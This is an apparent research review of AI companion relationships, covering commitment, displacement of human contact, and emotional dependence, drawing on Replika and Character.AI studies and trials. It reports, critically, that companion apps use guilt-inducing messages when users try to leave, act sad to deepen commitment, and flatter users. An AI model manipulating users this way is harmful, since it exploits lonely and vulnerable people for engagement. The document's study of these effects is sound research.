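Nearly all the participants were upset when Replika's developers removed erotic role-play. A 62-year-old man said he had cried, and that it was like hearing someone he loved say "let's just be friends". But many blamed the developers rather than the chatbot and saw their Replika as a fellow victim, and some felt closer to it afterwards. One user recalled wanting to be there for their Replika because it had once been there for them.

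According to Rusbult and colleagues, committed people are more likely to forgive a partner who behaves badly and less likely to retaliate, and they tend to play down the partner's faults and the appeal of other people. This goodwill can help a marriage survive a bad month. A user may extend the same goodwill to an AI companion, and keep paying for it, even while furious with the company that sells it.

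The study can't show how common this loyalty was. It had only 29 participants, and the most committed users were probably the easiest to find, because people who had quit Replika in disgust would have been less likely to be in its online communities or to call themselves partners of a chatbot they had deleted.

De Freitas and colleagues offer broader evidence that the bond was strong. They compared posts in a Replika community before and after the change, and found more signs of mourning and poorer mental health afterwards. In separate surveys, active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. They recruited participants for the closeness survey from Reddit forums for Replika users, so it too probably over-represents devoted users.

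The company's decision seems to have harmed users directly. But their grief is poor evidence of whether the relationship had been good for them before, because people grieve the end of bad marriages as well as good ones.

### Why people invest in a chatbot

People can become heavily invested in a companion app even though they can delete it in seconds. Some of that investment is money. A lifetime Replika subscription cost $299.99 at the time of De Freitas and colleagues' research. But most of the investment seems to come from everyday use. Young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said they grew more invested because the companion was always available, took little effort and could not be burdened by their problems. The paper also describes them including the companion in their daily routines and imagining a future together. One participant chatted with a companion from waking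 up until falling asleep.

Imagining a future together can keep someone in a relationship. Rusbult and colleagues summarise research finding that, between people, plans predict commitment beyond what partners have already put in. They suggest this is how couples with hardly any history can be very committed. A chatbot can start planning a wedding on the first evening, so its user may become committed after little time together. Approval from friends and family also tends to strengthen commitment between people. Many participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* felt ashamed of dating an AI, which might weaken their commitment or just lead them to hide it.

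*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which developed a scale for emotional bonds with AI, found that some users turned to the AI when they were distressed and also comforted it when it displayed distress. The paper suggests that the effort of comforting the AI may strengthen the bond. If so, a developer could make users more committed by having the chatbot act sad more often, without giving them anything of value.

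Developers also affect how much a user would lose by leaving. Investments bind people because they can't take them elsewhere. A companion's memory of two years of conversation is one such investment if it stays inside one app. If users could move that memory to a rival product, they would lose less by switching, though they might be just as attached to the character.

### Larger surveys

*Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (2025) tested the investment model on a larger sample of 446 American ChatGPT users, but did not focus on people who use chatbots as companions. Users who were more satisfied and more invested were more committed to ChatGPT, and more committed users were more likely to intend to keep using it. The quality of alternatives had no significant effect on commitment.

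The missing effect is surprising because, in relationships between people, alternatives have a standardised coefficient of about −0.22 when satisfaction and investments are in the same model. A survey of 446 people would very probably detect an effect of that size. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT users think of rival chatbots as the alternatives, and these do much the same things and cost little to try. People who thought ChatGPT was easy and fun to use also rated their alternatives more highly, which fits this explanation because they may have been rating AI chatbots in general.

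For someone who relies on an AI companion for company, the alternatives that matter are people. A lonely man might know of five other companion apps but have nobody he could phone. The ChatGPT result is therefore a good reason to specify which alternatives we mean, rather than to stop asking about them. A survey could ask separately about other apps, friends and family, and being alone.

*Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026) is the closest thing to a large test with companion users. The researchers used interdependence theory, though not the full investment model, to analyse 1,131 online posts and a survey of 610 people. Users who saw their companion as warm and available had what the researchers call a "positive" dependence, which was associated with feeling less vulnerable and with better wellbeing. But the companion's emotional abilities and the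 company's control over it were associated with a greater sense of unequal power, more vulnerability and worse wellbeing.

Both patterns can exist in one person, who may feel better for having the companion and worse for knowing that a company could change it overnight. The results are therefore evidence against treating all dependence as harm. They don't establish causation, because people who already felt well may have been more likely to describe their companion as warm.

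### Staying with a partner who does harm

Commitment is clearly separate from benefit in relationships with violent partners. In *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship* (1995), Rusbult and the psychologist John Martz used intake interviews from a shelter for battered women to study the women's circumstances, rather than assuming, as psychologists once widely did, that women who stayed must have something wrong with their personalities. Women were more committed if they had poorer economic alternatives, had more invested in the relationship (by being married, for instance) or had suffered less severe abuse. The more committed women were more likely to return to their partners as soon as they left the shelter.

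A woman with no income and nowhere to live may return to her partner because her other options look even worse. Rusbult and Martz called this nonvoluntary dependence. Her commitment score would be high and would correctly predict her return, but it would not be evidence that her partner was good for her.

Satisfaction still plays some part in commitment. In Rusbult and Martz's study, the link between the two was weak or absent, depending on how they measured it. But when Rhatigan and Axsom (2006) repeated the research in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, satisfaction, alternatives and investments each contributed separately to commitment. *College Women's Stay/Leave Decisions in Abusive Dating Relationships* followed 323 students over ten weeks. A model that combined these factors with others, such as distress and self-esteem,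 predicted which abused women left.

The comparison with AI companions has limits. A chatbot can't beat its user or empty their bank account, leaving one doesn't put anyone in physical danger, and most users don't depend on one for a home. But with a chatbot too, poor alternatives and large investments can keep someone in the relationship whether or not it does them good. An isolated user who has confided a great deal in a chatbot may be in that position, even if the app is easy to delete.

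An ordinary commitment questionnaire is not ideal for identifying people who feel stuck in a relationship, because commitment overlaps so much with satisfaction. *Running on empty* describes a scale that measures nonvoluntary dependence directly. Scores on the scale correlated with commitment, investments and alternatives, but not with satisfaction. A version for AI companion users might identify those who feel stuck, though researchers would first have to check that the questions make sense for an app.

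### What a high commitment score can show

If commitment works with chatbots as it does between people, a high commitment score means the user will probably keep using the companion for as long as the company lets them. It may also help identify who would be hurt most if the companion changed or disappeared. A company planning to close an app could use these scores to decide whom to warn first and support most.

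The score can't show whether the user is better off, partly because very different situations produce the same number. Priya and Marcus, in another invented example, are equally dependent on their companions and equally committed to them:

| | Outcomes | CL | Best alternative | Investments | Satisfaction | Dependence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
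| Marcus | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Priya enjoys her AI companion and also has good friends. Marcus is disappointed with his but has few alternatives. A researcher would need to ask about satisfaction and alternatives separately to tell their situations apart.

Even with these answers, we would not know whether Marcus is being harmed. His companion is disappointing, but it is still worth more to him than his best alternative, so taking it away might leave him worse off. The formula for dependence closely resembles the comparison that defines harm, W(companion) − W(alternative). Taken literally, Owen's dependence of 5 means he gains five times as much from his companion as Nadia does from hers.

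That reading could be right, but it requires two assumptions. One is that the outcomes users perceive match their wellbeing. Owen might value the late-night chats highly and overlook the harm to his sleep. The other is that the companion hasn't changed his alternatives. If Owen had no friends to begin with, the companion may be doing him a lot of good. But suppose he had friends worth 7 to him and lost touch with them because he spent his evenings chatting. The companion gives him 6, so he is worse off by 1, yet his dependence is still 5 because his best remaining alternative is worth 1.

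Committed people also tend to play down their alternatives, so Owen may underrate the friends he still has. Asking him how much he likes the companion, or how long he wants to keep it, wouldn't reveal any of this. A researcher would have to find out whom he spent his evenings with before he downloaded the app, ideally by asking him at the time.

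## Alternatives: whether AI companions take the place of other people

For most users, the main alternative to an AI companion is other people. Someone with few friends may turn to a companion because they have nobody else to talk to. But a companion can also become an alternative to a friend or spouse, and make that person easier to neglect or leave. In the investment model, a better alternative lowers commitment to a relationship even if satisfaction stays the same, and in principle that alternative could be a chatbot.

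Psychologists call it displacement when time or attention moves from other people to an AI companion. They had a similar worry about the early internet. Robert Kraut co-wrote a 1998 paper on whether going online reduced people's social involvement, and he also co-wrote two studies that test for displacement among Character.AI users. Phones and social media connect people to each other, whereas someone can spend an evening with a chatbot without talking to another person. *Living with AI Companions* points out that the user's friends and family then lose company too.

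### When displacement does harm

Whether displacement harms a user depends on what the companion replaced. To use invented numbers, suppose a man gets 3 points of wellbeing from an hour with his companion, 6 from an hour with friends and 1 from an hour of television. If a share d of his chatting replaces time with friends, and the rest replaces television, each hour of chatting changes his wellbeing by

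3 − [6d + 1 × (1 − d)] = 2 − 5d

The user gains 2 points for each hour of chatting that replaces television and loses 3 for each hour that replaces time with friends. He breaks even when 40% of his chatting replaces time with friends and the rest replaces television.

This treats each hour separately, but friendships need upkeep. A friend who is turned down five times may stop asking, so the hours he skips now could mean he loses even more time with friends later. Researchers can't observe d either, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as whether heavy users see less of other people.

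### Do people with few friends turn to companions?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The paper is the published version of *The Rise of AI Companions*. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they could comfortably talk to about private matters. 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. The researchers used AI models to sort these chats by purpose.

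People with fewer confidants were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but the link was weak (coefficient −0.03). Stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to what people do. Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason, yet slightly over half described their chatbots with terms like "friend" or "romantic partner", according to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*.

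The researchers then examined how chatbot use and human support were related to wellbeing. The coefficients below come from several models, so they are not exactly comparable.

| Predictor | Coefficient for wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Companionship is the main reason for use | −0.48 |
| User describes the chatbot as a companion | −0.32 |
| More of the donated chats are for companionship | −0.27 |
| More intense use | 0.27 |
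| More willingness to confide in chatbots (among people with other main reasons for use) | 0.08 |
| More relatives and friends to confide in | 0.49 to 0.51 |

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower, apparently on a seven-point wellbeing scale, than otherwise similar people who used them mainly for something else, such as entertainment. Companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing no matter how the researchers identified it, so the wording of one question is unlikely to explain the link.

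Zhang and colleagues' coefficients imply that heavy companion users were about as well off as light ones. Among people who mainly used chatbots for other reasons, wellbeing was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, the difference was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points, or practically nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that companionship use had a stronger link with low wellbeing among intense users, but this is because heavy users with other reasons were better off than light users with other reasons.

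Even that advantage may be weak evidence about chatting itself. The intensity scale measures how long people chat, but also whether they are proud to tell others about it and would be sorry to lose it. People who feel good about life in general may score higher on questions about such feelings.

The pattern was worse for confiding. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to confide in chatbots had lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). A person in distress has more to confide, so the lower wellbeing could easily reflect distress that was already there. The differences between companion users and others, for both intensity and confiding, were also statistically clear only when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for use, which left a fairly small group of companion users.

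### Can a companion make up for missing friends?

If AI companions made up for a lack of friends, having few confidants should matter less to the wellbeing of people who use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. The link between confidants and wellbeing was about the same for companion users and others, and a further test suggested that any difference was too small to matter. Lonely people may still have felt better for having a companion, but as a group their wellbeing was still lower than that of people with more friends.

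They did find that having confidants was less strongly linked to wellbeing among more intense users (a difference of −0.11 for each standard deviation of intensity). They interpret this to mean that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human relationships.

The same number also supports a more hopeful reading, that intense use might do more for people who have few others to talk to. In that model, each standard deviation increase in intensity was associated with 0.25 points more wellbeing for someone with an average number of confidants, 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. The statistics can't show which reading is right, because both describe the same pattern.

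In this model, people with small social networks had lower wellbeing, but the intense users among them were better off than the light users. Stanford's article about the research instead reports that intense use by people with small networks was correlated with poor wellbeing.

Participants also described in their own words how chatbots had affected them. One user wrote "I do not talk to my husband anymore", and another had stopped making friends and become very lonely. Others said they practised social skills with chatbots, and one used them in role-playing games like Dungeons & Dragons, which made the games more fun for the human players too. These accounts show that a companion can distance people from each other or give them something to do together. They don't show which is more common, because the survey asked everyone to describe both a positive and a negative influence.

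### The same users a year later

A follow-up study is more useful for testing displacement because it can show what happens to people as they keep using a companion. The same research group surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later.

Chatbot use tended to become more personal. Among the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people who started using chatbots for entertainment apparently came to use them for companionship. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start later used them more for companionship (β = 0.32) and confided in them more (β = 0.28), even after the researchers accounted for initial levels of both.

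In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person. The coefficient was −0.17 for intensity, −0.15 for confiding and −0.14 for companionship use. By comparison, the coefficient for being male was about −0.22 in the same models. People who spent less time with others also had lower wellbeing (β between 0.14 and 0.15).

The researchers multiplied these two links to estimate how much of the relationship between chatbot use and wellbeing might run through human contact, which statisticians call an indirect effect. For intensity this gives

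−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This effect is tiny. If it were the same size on the 100-point WHO-5 wellbeing scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about half a point lower through this pathway.

*Living with AI Companions* overstates its result when it concludes that reduced contact with people "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The intensity of chatbot use had a total coefficient of −0.08, of which about −0.02, less than a third, ran through in-person contact. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that only means the researchers couldn't rule out zero. When they excluded people who had quit chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and statistically significant.

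The study also can't establish that contact fell, because the researchers asked about it only in the second survey. The heavy users may have been seeing just as few people a year earlier. And since this analysis uses measures of chatbot use, contact and wellbeing taken at the same time, any of them could have affected the others. Someone who becomes depressed may stop going out and start using a chatbot more. Losing a job could also produce the whole pattern, because the question about contact included time with coworkers.

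The wellbeing score also makes the link with contact harder to interpret, because three of its six questions are about loneliness, support and belonging. People who spend more time with others will probably score higher on these questions almost by definition, whether or not their mood is better.

Early use had no clear direct link with wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03 for intensity) once the researchers accounted for people's initial wellbeing and later use. A negative link would have been a stronger sign of harm. The researchers also estimated people's use at points between the surveys. Estimated use was negatively linked with wellbeing throughout, but the link was weaker at points closer to the first survey. We would expect this pattern if low wellbeing and heavy use tend to occur together, though it doesn't rule out an effect of recent use.

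The study also lost about 63% of its original participants by the second survey, largely because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less intense users at the start and had lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who dropped out. The study may well have missed heavy users whose lives got much worse, or who fell in love.

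The study is still useful evidence that heavier chatbot use and less human contact go together. Its estimates suggest that the average loss of wellbeing through reduced contact is small, even if the chatbot causes all of it. The average could hide larger losses, though, such as that of the user who no longer talked to their husband.

### When the companion competes with a partner

An AI companion might also weaken a user's relationship with a particular person. The Wheatley Institute, which published *Secret Soulmates* with the Institute for Family Studies, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It compared the 9% who often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI companion to everyone else, including occasional users, and adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

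| Human relationship | Other participants | Regular companion users | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly stable | 42.4% | 28.2% | 46% lower |
| Good communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | 40% lower |
| Highly satisfying | 49.3% | 56.9% | 36% higher |

The institute describes the first result as a 46% lower likelihood of being in a stable relationship, but the 46% is a difference in odds, which are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. The odds were 0.74 for other participants (0.424 ÷ 0.576) and 0.39 for regular users. The percentage in a stable relationship was 14 points lower among regular users, or about a third lower. This is still a large difference, much larger than any in the Character.AI follow-up.

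Regular users had less stable relationships but were more satisfied with them. The investment model offers an explanation. If a woman is happy with her boyfriend but also has an appealing AI companion, she could stay just as satisfied with him but become less committed, because being without him no longer looks so bad.

Under the model, a companion could also reduce satisfaction by raising what people expect from a partner. Many regular users wished their partner behaved more like the AI (50% according to the report's summary, 60% according to its main text). If such comparisons had seriously damaged their relationships, we would expect lower satisfaction, but the survey didn't find it. Of the separate aspects of satisfaction, only satisfaction with physical intimacy was higher among regular users, who also reported having sex with their human partner more often.

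However, the survey can't show that companions made anyone's relationship less stable. A man who already thinks his relationship is ending might download an AI girlfriend for comfort. The researchers also didn't follow the couples over time, so "stability" means participants' answers to three questions rather than whether they stayed together.

Secrecy could also be part of the explanation. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the companion. Hiding the companion might damage a relationship more than chatting with it does, or people might hide it because they and their partner already communicate badly.

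The publishers' aims are also relevant to how they present these results. The Wheatley Institute's stated mission includes strengthening the family, and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage. *Secret Soulmates* calls relationships with AI "counterfeit", and a heading in its summary states that companions "decrease the stability" of human relationships, though the text below acknowledges that the direction is unclear. This is a good reason to rely on the figures more than the headings, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

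Hakala's (2026) thesis, *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction*, also found that people who used romantic AI companions had less stable human relationships. But it almost certainly uses the same data as *Secret Soulmates*, so it adds little independent support. Hakala co-wrote *Secret Soulmates*, and both studies cover the same number of people in the same age group.

The thesis is more useful as a check on how much the results depend on the analysis. Companion use was associated with lower stability in both analyses. In the thesis, however, companion use had no clear overall link with satisfaction, only a link among people who found their companions very realistic. The finding of lower stability is therefore firmer, while the finding of higher satisfaction may depend on how researchers define a user.

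### Virtual partners and plans to marry

For single people, an AI companion might compete with a future human partner. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had had a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. The researchers asked them about their experiences with the character and whether they intended to marry a real person.

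In the study, people who felt close to their virtual partner and found the relationship authentic were less interested in marriage, and this was especially true of men. But people who felt happy and competent in the relationship had more positive attitudes to marriage and were more confident that they could get married. People who were deeply immersed in virtual romance were more likely to endorse traditional norms about marriage, although the researchers had expected them to care less about social norms.

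A shy man might gain confidence from a virtual girlfriend but also feel less need for a human one. The stronger effect would determine whether he became more or less likely to marry.

The findings may not apply well to today's AI companions. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers recruited players of romance games such as *Light and Night*, then found other participants through them. A character in a romance game may affect people differently from a chatbot that can discuss their day. The researchers also surveyed participants only once, and people who didn't want to marry may have been more drawn to virtual partners in the first place.

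### How one good conversation could lead to another

A chatbot can start to take the place of friends without the user deciding that it should. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come across emotional support from AI by accident. For example, someone asks ChatGPT to help write a tense email, mentions being upset with a colleague, and gets a kind reply. Shi and colleagues think this experience makes people more likely to turn to AI next time and less likely to turn to a person. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices affect which later choices seem attractive.

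Suppose that when Leila is upset, she expects a call to her sister to be worth 5 and a chat with an AI to be worth 3, so she calls her sister. One night her sister is asleep, so Leila tries the AI, and the chat turns out to be worth 6. If she averages her old estimate with this experience, her estimate for the AI rises to 4.5. After a second chat worth 6, it rises to 5.25, and she starts choosing the AI even when her sister is awake.

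Leila's sister is no less helpful than before, but Leila now calls her less often and so has fewer chances to find out whether a call would be worth more than 5. If Leila's preference for the AI is mistaken, it could last a long time because she rarely tests it. Her sister may also get used to not hearing from her.

Shi and colleagues argue that AI has a stronger pull than a new human confidant would, because it is always available and never tired or distracted. People may also worry about burdening a friend. Companies can add to the pull by training chatbots to flatter users and remember what they say.

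The main evidence comes from a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss their own problems with a person or an AI.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
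|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is better evidence of cause than the surveys of companion users. Talking to an AI about personal matters probably made people more willing to do so again. Five minutes a day was enough, and nobody had instructed ChatGPT to act as a companion.

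The trial supports only part of the argument, though. Participants had these conversations for a month, so the trial doesn't show that a single good experience changes what people do. Those who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences, which weakens the idea that using AI for ordinary tasks leads people to use it for emotional support. Everyday use may have that effect only if the conversation turns personal, and the trial doesn't show how often this happens outside a study.

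Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences can differ from behaviour. Someone may tell a researcher that they would rather talk to an AI and still call their sister that evening. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, who found that people chose to receive human empathy even though they rated AI empathy more highly.

A change in preference isn't necessarily harmful. People who had never discussed a problem with an AI may have learned that doing so was more useful than they thought. The change becomes a problem if they stop seeking support that would have done them more good.

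### Replacing people or adding to them

Many companion users may have little human company for the AI to replace. For someone who is housebound and talks to a chatbot instead of watching television, d in the earlier formula is close to zero, and the companion could be a clear gain. A companion might also help people build relationships if they use it to rehearse difficult conversations.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both sides of this question. The study compared changes in companion users' Reddit posts with changes in those of similar people. Companion users came to write more about other people and express more grief, but they also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users described emotional validation and practising social situations, but also relying too much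 on the companion and withdrawing from people.

A companion can also replace some of a person's human contact while adding to other contact. In the Wheatley Institute's survey, 68% of users with a human partner said companions enhanced their real-life relationships, and 54% said they used companions to replace human ones. These figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% said both. For example, a woman might use a chatbot to calm down before talking to her husband, but also stop phoning a friend she used to complain to.

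There is fairly good evidence that companion use is associated with limited or unstable social lives, but much weaker evidence that it causes them, although the ChatGPT trial makes it plausible that it contributes. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study that found links in both directions, from loneliness to companion use and from companion use to later loneliness. If both links are causal, companion use can be both a response to isolation and a source of it.

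To tell whether AI companions replace human contact or add to it, researchers would need to measure that contact before people start using a companion and several times afterwards. Contact should hold steady or rise with use if companions mostly add to people's social lives, but fall more than it does among similar non-users if companions displace other people. Asking about particular relationships would also help, since an extra hour with coworkers could hide the loss of an hour with a close friend.

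This would still miss some losses among the most isolated users. Someone who sees nobody can't see fewer people, but a companion might make them less likely to join a club or answer a neighbour's message. Researchers would have to ask about such attempts directly, for instance when the person was last invited somewhere and whether they went.

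## Dependence: when wanting the companion outlasts enjoying it

Someone can keep up all their friendships and still find it hard to do without an AI companion. People call this dependence, but they also use the word for at least two other things, which are often harmless.

In the investment model, dependence means having no better option. A man who has nobody to see in the evenings depends on his companion in this sense, even if he isn't upset when the app is down. Dependence can also mean ordinary reliance on someone close, as when a woman phones her husband after every bad day at work. Emotional dependence means needing the companion to cope, and either feeling distressed without it or finding it hard to cut down. A popular student with plenty of better options could still be emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

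Psychotherapy researchers have also had to separate these meanings, because patients often come to depend on their therapists. *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* describes a questionnaire that separately scores needing contact with the therapist, seeing no alternative source of help, and being submissive. Patients who scored higher on any of the three tended to report a better working relationship with their therapist. Their total scores were almost unrelated to how much social support they had (r = −0.08). Heavy reliance on a source of help therefore doesn't show that the help is bad or that the person is isolated.

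### Why relying on a partner is usually healthy

Attachment theory began as an explanation of why infants cling to, cry for and follow the people who look after them. These behaviours keep a caregiver close, which protects the child from predators, hunger and injury, as *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships* explains. Psychologists later applied the theory to adults, who also have attachment figures, the people they turn to for safety and comfort. They recognise an attachment by four signs:

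- seeking closeness, or wanting to be near the other person or in touch with them
- safe haven, or going to them for comfort when upset
- secure base, or feeling secure enough because of them to go off and try things
- separation distress, or being upset when they are away or lost

A partner is usually the main attachment figure for adults in committed relationships. In *Attachment Networks in Committed Couples*, partners were people's first choice for all four attachment functions, and the partner was a full attachment figure for almost 60% of participants. People relied on partners most for closeness and least as a secure base. Young adults spread these functions more widely, according to *Attachment networks in young adults*. They would miss a partner most, but parents remained very important as a secure base.

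Missing someone and wanting to be near them are normal parts of a close relationship. Relying on someone can even make people more independent. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) reports two studies of couples that used questionnaires, observation and experiments that varied the help a partner gave. The hypothesis was that people become more self-sufficient when their partners respond sensitively to their need for help. For example, a man who knows his wife will comfort him if a job interview goes badly may find it easier to apply.

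If companions worked the same way, a user who relied on one in the evenings might do more during the day. Healthily reliant and emotionally dependent users may both seek closeness, look for comfort and feel sad when the companion is gone. The secure base is therefore the most useful of the four signs for telling them apart.

### The case that companions attract unusually strong attachment

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four signs, and that companions can provoke stronger attachment than most other things people get attached to. The paper compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features, such as responding to the person, seeming to understand them, always being available and not judging them. Only AI companions have all seven. Humans are less reliably available and more judgmental,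 and pets don't validate a person's feelings in the same way.

There is some evidence for three of the signs. In interviews, 14 Replika users said they used the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. Devoted Replika users surveyed by De Freitas and colleagues felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users in a similar survey felt less close to the chatbot than to people in every type of human relationship. Another survey suggests separation distress, because Replika users expected to mourn only a beloved pet more than their companion, among the losses it covered. Companions may also serve as a safe haven for some teenagers, since 12% of 1,060 American teenagers in another survey had used them for emotional or mental health support.

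Some of these signs could have other explanations. For example, people check the news every night before bed, and few of them are attached to it. A list of features also can't show how strong an attachment will be, because some features may matter more than others. De Freitas's list leaves out things that a chatbot lacks, such as touch and practical help.

De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not get it. Few studies have compared such effects with those of other kinds of support, so it is hard to say whether companions are good at providing a secure base.

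### When the chatbot seems to need the user

People also have what attachment researchers call a caregiving system, which motivates them to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. Pets and other people can activate it, and so can a chatbot that claims to be lonely. De Freitas thinks this gives users a second reason to stay, because closing the app means giving up a source of comfort and also seems like abandoning someone in need.

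Companies that earn more when people chat longer have a reason to encourage dependence. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics kept participants chatting longer in an experiment with people from the general population.

If De Freitas is right, a companion could displace friends for reasons that have little to do with comfort. A widow might still need plenty of company but spend her care on a chatbot that seems to miss her, and so have less care left for her neighbours. De Freitas suggests that adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable.

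If the argument is right, guilt-inducing goodbyes should work better on users who are already attached. Feeling responsible for the AI should also help explain why companion users see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from the AI. Researchers could test both predictions. Until they do, it remains possible that people stay after a guilt-inducing message because they are curious or annoyed.

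### How quickly a new chatbot can feel like an old one

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested how fast attachment to a companion can form. Speed matters because if attachment took years, only long-term users would be at much risk of emotional dependence. The researchers recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI and had them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Participants used 22 measures to rate their own companion before the study and the new chatbot after every chat.

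The researchers report that ratings of the new chatbot began to approach those of the established companion in the third week, and they classify 16 of the 22 measures as converging. The table shows how many points higher participants rated their own companion than the new chatbot on three of the measures, each scored on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
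| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Relationship intensity, such as finding it irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal, or expecting to feel restless or troubled without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The attachment gap started out small and shrank after the second week, but by week 4 it was only slightly smaller than after the first chat. Most of the narrowing was therefore a recovery from a dip in week 2. Participants seem to have transferred their feelings about their own companion to the new chatbot almost at once. People who had never used a companion might take much longer to become attached.

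Participants could feel attached to a new chatbot after four chats, but throughout the study they expected to miss it much less than their own companion. Since this expected distress, or withdrawal, is part of emotional dependence, the result suggests that dependence develops more slowly than attachment. On most measures where ratings of the new chatbot and the companion were converging, Hwang and colleagues estimate that they would become equal after five to eight chats, but this estimate comes from only four weeks of data. About a quarter of participants had also dropped out by week 4, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more.

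### A trial that adjusted a chatbot's warmth

Researchers have to control a companion's behaviour to find out how it affects people over time. After the survey of 2,028 British adults described earlier, Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial with the same people. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that researchers can download and modify internally.

As a language model produces a reply, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, another list of numbers they could add to the activations. Adding it made replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made replies colder and more formal.

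The researchers could also add or subtract half of the vector, which gave them five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the ordinary model at 0. They used a vector instead of instructing the model to be warm or cold because users can get a model to abandon such instructions. When the researchers simulated this, the instructed models' scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's hardly changed.

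The researchers randomly assigned each participant one setting, a topic (either personal and emotional matters or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished the trial. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered more questions a month later.

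### Enjoyment fell while sadness at parting rose

Kirk and colleagues aimed to separate liking from wanting, a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure of an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still feel a strong urge to play a slot machine long after it stopped being fun.

The trial measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot after each conversation. The main measure of wanting was how strongly they agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

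| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell 0.17 per session with warm chatbots, rose 0.19 with cold ones |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change in the difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
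| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more in the last. The gap narrowed partly because the warm chatbots became about 3 points less engaging over the month, and partly because people got used to the cold ones and came to enjoy them more. The warm chatbots' novelty had worn off a little, but participants hadn't come to dislike them.

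The rise in sadness is harder to interpret, partly because it came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They may have grown steadily more attached and noticed it only when the end was near. Or they may have been sad because something pleasant was ending, as people are on the last day of a holiday. Sadness that something is over is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people rarely feel it about things they don't like.

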